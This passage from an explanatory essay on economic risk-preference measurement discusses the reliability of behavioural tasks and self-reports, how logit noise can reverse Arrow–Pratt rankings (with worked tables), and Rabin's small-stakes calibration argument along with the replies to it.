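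Reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. It averaged 0.25 for behavioural tasks and 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks. Random error keeps the correlation between two measures from exceeding the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two typical behavioural tasks that limit is 0.25, and their average correlation was 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by 0.25 suggests a correlation of about 0.8 between the underlying preferences. This is only a rough estimate, because the averages come from different sets of measures. Still, random error could account for most of the disagreement in how behavioural tasks rank people.

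Bagaïni and colleagues are more sceptical of this explanation. In their analysis, differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how closely pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures belonged to the same category and concerned the same area of life mattered much more. However, the analysis only explains why some pairs agree more than others. If nearly all behavioural tasks are unreliable, unreliability will lower all their correlations but explain little of the difference between them.

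Noise is a much weaker explanation for the gap between behavioural tasks and self-reports. It would limit the correlation for such a pair to about 0.39, but the average correlation was around 0.1 or less. Renato Frey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from 39 measures taken from the same people. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that they extracted a general factor of risk preference, which accounted for 61 per cent of the variation their model explained, and seven specific factors, one of which was for choices between monetary lotteries. When about a hundred participants returned six months later, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, which *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* describes as higher than that of any behavioural measure. But the general factor reflected the questionnaires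 much more than the experimental tasks, so we can infer little about a person's Arrow–Pratt coefficient from her score on it.

A stable general attitude may not predict behaviour very well either. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) measured how attracted people were to risk, in general and in six areas of life, and separately measured how often they took risks. The general measure predicted this frequency poorly.

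### Different coefficients or the wrong model

Random error should change the average coefficient from task to task only if a task's design turns errors into bias, which some designs do. Someone who stops the bomb task at random will collect 50 boxes on average, like a risk-neutral person, but someone who picks one of the five lotteries at random will average the third, like a clearly risk-averse person. People who make more mistakes can therefore seem more cautious in one task and less cautious in another. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found a pattern of this kind. Cognitive ability was unrelated to risk tolerance on average across behavioural tasks, but the relationship varied widely between tasks because of how they presented the choices.

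Holzmeister and Stefan argue that their students' choices were not mistakes. Immediately after each task, they asked the students how risky their decision had been. Students rated their decisions as riskier in the tasks that gave lower estimates of risk aversion. Students who were better with numbers or understood the tasks better did not have more stable coefficients. On this evidence, people knowingly take different amounts of risk in different tasks.

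If so, we could give each person a separate coefficient for each kind of decision. The results on stakes and on the similarity of domains fit this explanation, since rankings are most stable between closely related decisions. But with a new coefficient for every task, expected utility could fit almost any set of choices and would predict nothing about the next task. The students' ratings also don't distinguish this explanation from probability weighting or loss aversion, because a person who weights probabilities or dislikes losses would also know that she had taken more risk in one task than in another.

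The third possibility is that the same stable preferences underlie all the choices but expected utility describes them wrongly. For example, a household that overweights small probabilities will seem to have a higher coefficient when claims are rare. According to Einav and colleagues, the researchers who rejected a single coefficient for car and home deductibles later explained the differences with a model outside expected utility. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, assumed that preferences were stable instead of testing it, and used each household's three deductible choices to bound the parameters of a model that includes expected utility and several alternatives. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues review estimates of both kinds of model in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*.

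A richer model does not remove all the disagreement. Andreas Pedroni and colleagues compared six laboratory methods in 2017. Holzmeister and Stefan report that the participants' choices in that study varied substantially between methods, even after corrections for measurement error and numerical skill. Individual participants also did not consistently follow either expected utility or prospect theory, its best-known rival, from one task to the next.

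The three explanations are hard to separate because a test of any one assumes something about the other two. Showing that a person's coefficient has changed, for example, requires the right model of both her choices and her errors. Noise seems to explain much of why behavioural tasks rank people differently. It explains much less of the change in the average coefficient between tasks, or of the weak link between lottery choices and self-reports.

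### How noise can reverse a ranking

Economists usually allow for noise by adding a random error to the difference in expected utility between two options. This can make the Arrow–Pratt coefficient rank people wrongly even if expected utility is the right model and all the choices are of the same kind.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Her utility is (1 − exp(−ρx))/ρ, which is a form of CARA utility with a slope of one at zero. Let D be the gamble's expected utility minus the utility of 40. In the logit model, the probability that she chooses the gamble is

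1 / (1 + exp(−λD))

where λ measures her sensitivity to differences in utility. When λ is very large she nearly always chooses the better option, and when it is zero she chooses at random. With λ equal to 1, the results are as follows.

| Coefficient ρ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | D | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.0 | −1.36 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 13.7 | −7.36 | 0.06% |
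| 0.2 | 3.5 | −2.50 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.50 | 38% |

The agent with a coefficient of 1 values the gamble at less than one unit of money, yet she chooses it nearly twice as often as the agent who values it at 38. This happens because her utility is almost flat above 40. Its total range is only 1/ρ, so when ρ is high, every difference in utility is small relative to the error, and the probability of choosing either option approaches one half.

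Without noise, the unit of utility has no effect on behaviour. In the logit model it does, because the error has a fixed size in that unit. Setting the slope of the utility function to one at zero therefore makes the most risk-averse agents choose the most randomly.

Nathaniel Wilcox drew attention to this problem in 2011, and Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester analysed it in general in 2018. Holzmeister and Stefan describe two practical consequences. First, the same frequency of choices can correspond to two different coefficients. In the example, an agent who takes the gamble 20 per cent of the time could have a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.37. Second, the estimates can have an upper limit. The chance of choosing the gamble is lowest when ρ is about 0.037, so the model would assign that coefficient to someone who never took the gamble, however risk-averse she was.

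One remedy is to put the randomness in the coefficient instead of the utility difference. In a random-parameter model, the agent draws a new coefficient for each choice from a distribution around her own average and then chooses without error. She takes the gamble whenever the draw is below about 0.0082, the value at which the gamble is worth exactly 40 to her. Raising her average always makes her less likely to take the gamble.

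Wilcox's remedy, known as contextual utility, keeps the error in the utility difference but first divides the difference by the utility range of the outcomes on offer. Here that range is u(100) − u(0). Since u(0) is zero, the scaled difference is

½ − u(40)/u(100)

An agent who is more risk-averse in Pratt's sense has a higher ratio u(40)/u(100), so she is less likely to choose the gamble. The next table compares the three models when the random coefficient has a logistic distribution with a scale of 0.01 and the sensitivity to the scaled difference is 10.

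| Average coefficient | Plain logit | Random parameter | Contextual scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 46% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 8% | almost 0 | 0.672% |
| 1 | 38% | almost 0 | 0.669% |

Both remedies restore the ranking, but each has a drawback. Under contextual scaling, choices here would hardly distinguish agents with coefficients of 0.2 and 1. A random-parameter agent never chooses an option that is worse in every outcome, although real participants sometimes do. Holzmeister and Stefan kept the usual model, partly because they would have lost observations with the random-parameter model. They thought the ranking problem was unlikely to affect their averages, since very few of their students were extremely risk-averse.

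### Small stakes and large stakes

The prizes in these experiments are a few euros, while people's investments and insurance can involve much of their wealth. In 2000 Matthew Rabin argued that no plausible utility function of wealth can explain caution over both small and large stakes.

Suppose Ann refuses an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100, and would do so at any level of wealth. Her refusal at wealth w means that

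u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Because u is concave, the left side is at least 110 times the marginal utility at w + 110, and the right side is at most 100 times the marginal utility at w − 100. Therefore

u'(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u'(w − 100)

Her marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh with every 210 of additional wealth. This seems a modest decline, but it compounds. After a gain of 10,000, an extra unit of money is worth little more than 1 per cent of what it is worth to her now. Even an unlimited gain is worth at most

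210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

in units of money at her current marginal utility. In the other direction, her marginal utility rises by at least one tenth with every 210 that she loses, so losing 1,680 costs her at least 2,400 in the same units. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 or winning any sum, even a billion. Rabin's sharper calculation reduces the loss to 1,000.

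Insurance choices can lead to the same conclusion. The household that paid 20 dollars to lower its car deductible by 250 dollars had a coefficient of at least 0.0013. If its coefficient were that high at every level of wealth, it would refuse a bet with a 50% chance of losing about 520 dollars, no matter how much it could win otherwise.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano replied in 2006 that the premise is the problem. Someone who refuses a small gamble at every wealth level in a range must have at least a certain degree of risk aversion throughout that range, and they argued that this minimum is too high to fit empirical estimates of the coefficient. For Ann's gamble, a CARA agent refuses only if her coefficient is above about 0.0009. At a wealth of 300,000, that is a relative risk aversion of about 270. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses the gamble only if her wealth is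 below 1,100, and one with a constant relative risk aversion of 5 refuses only below about 5,500. Such agents would refuse the small gamble when poor but accept it when richer, so their refusals don't imply absurd choices about large gambles.

The reply accepts Rabin's deduction, and the remaining empirical question is how rich people can be and still refuse such a gamble. The difficulty arises even if they refuse it only over a limited range of wealth. Suppose Ann would refuse it only if her wealth were between 2,000 below and 10,000 above its current level. The same calculation shows that she must also refuse an even chance of losing 2,000 or winning 80,000. If people with substantial savings do refuse the small gamble over a range like this, a smooth utility function of wealth can't describe them unless they are also extraordinarily cautious about large gambles. A kink at current wealth,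 or first-order risk aversion of the kind that probability weighting produces, would explain why they refuse small gambles without implying extraordinary caution about large ones.

Most laboratory estimates avoid the problem by applying the utility function to the prize alone. In Innsbruck, relative risk aversion was about 0.6 for prizes of around 12 euros, or an absolute coefficient of 0.05 per euro. If a student with total wealth of 20,000 euros applied the same function to her wealth instead, her absolute coefficient would be 0.00003 per euro and she would be practically risk-neutral in all four tasks. The laboratory coefficient therefore describes how people treat a gamble separately from their other wealth, whereas the theorems about the Arrow–Pratt coefficient concern utility of total wealth.
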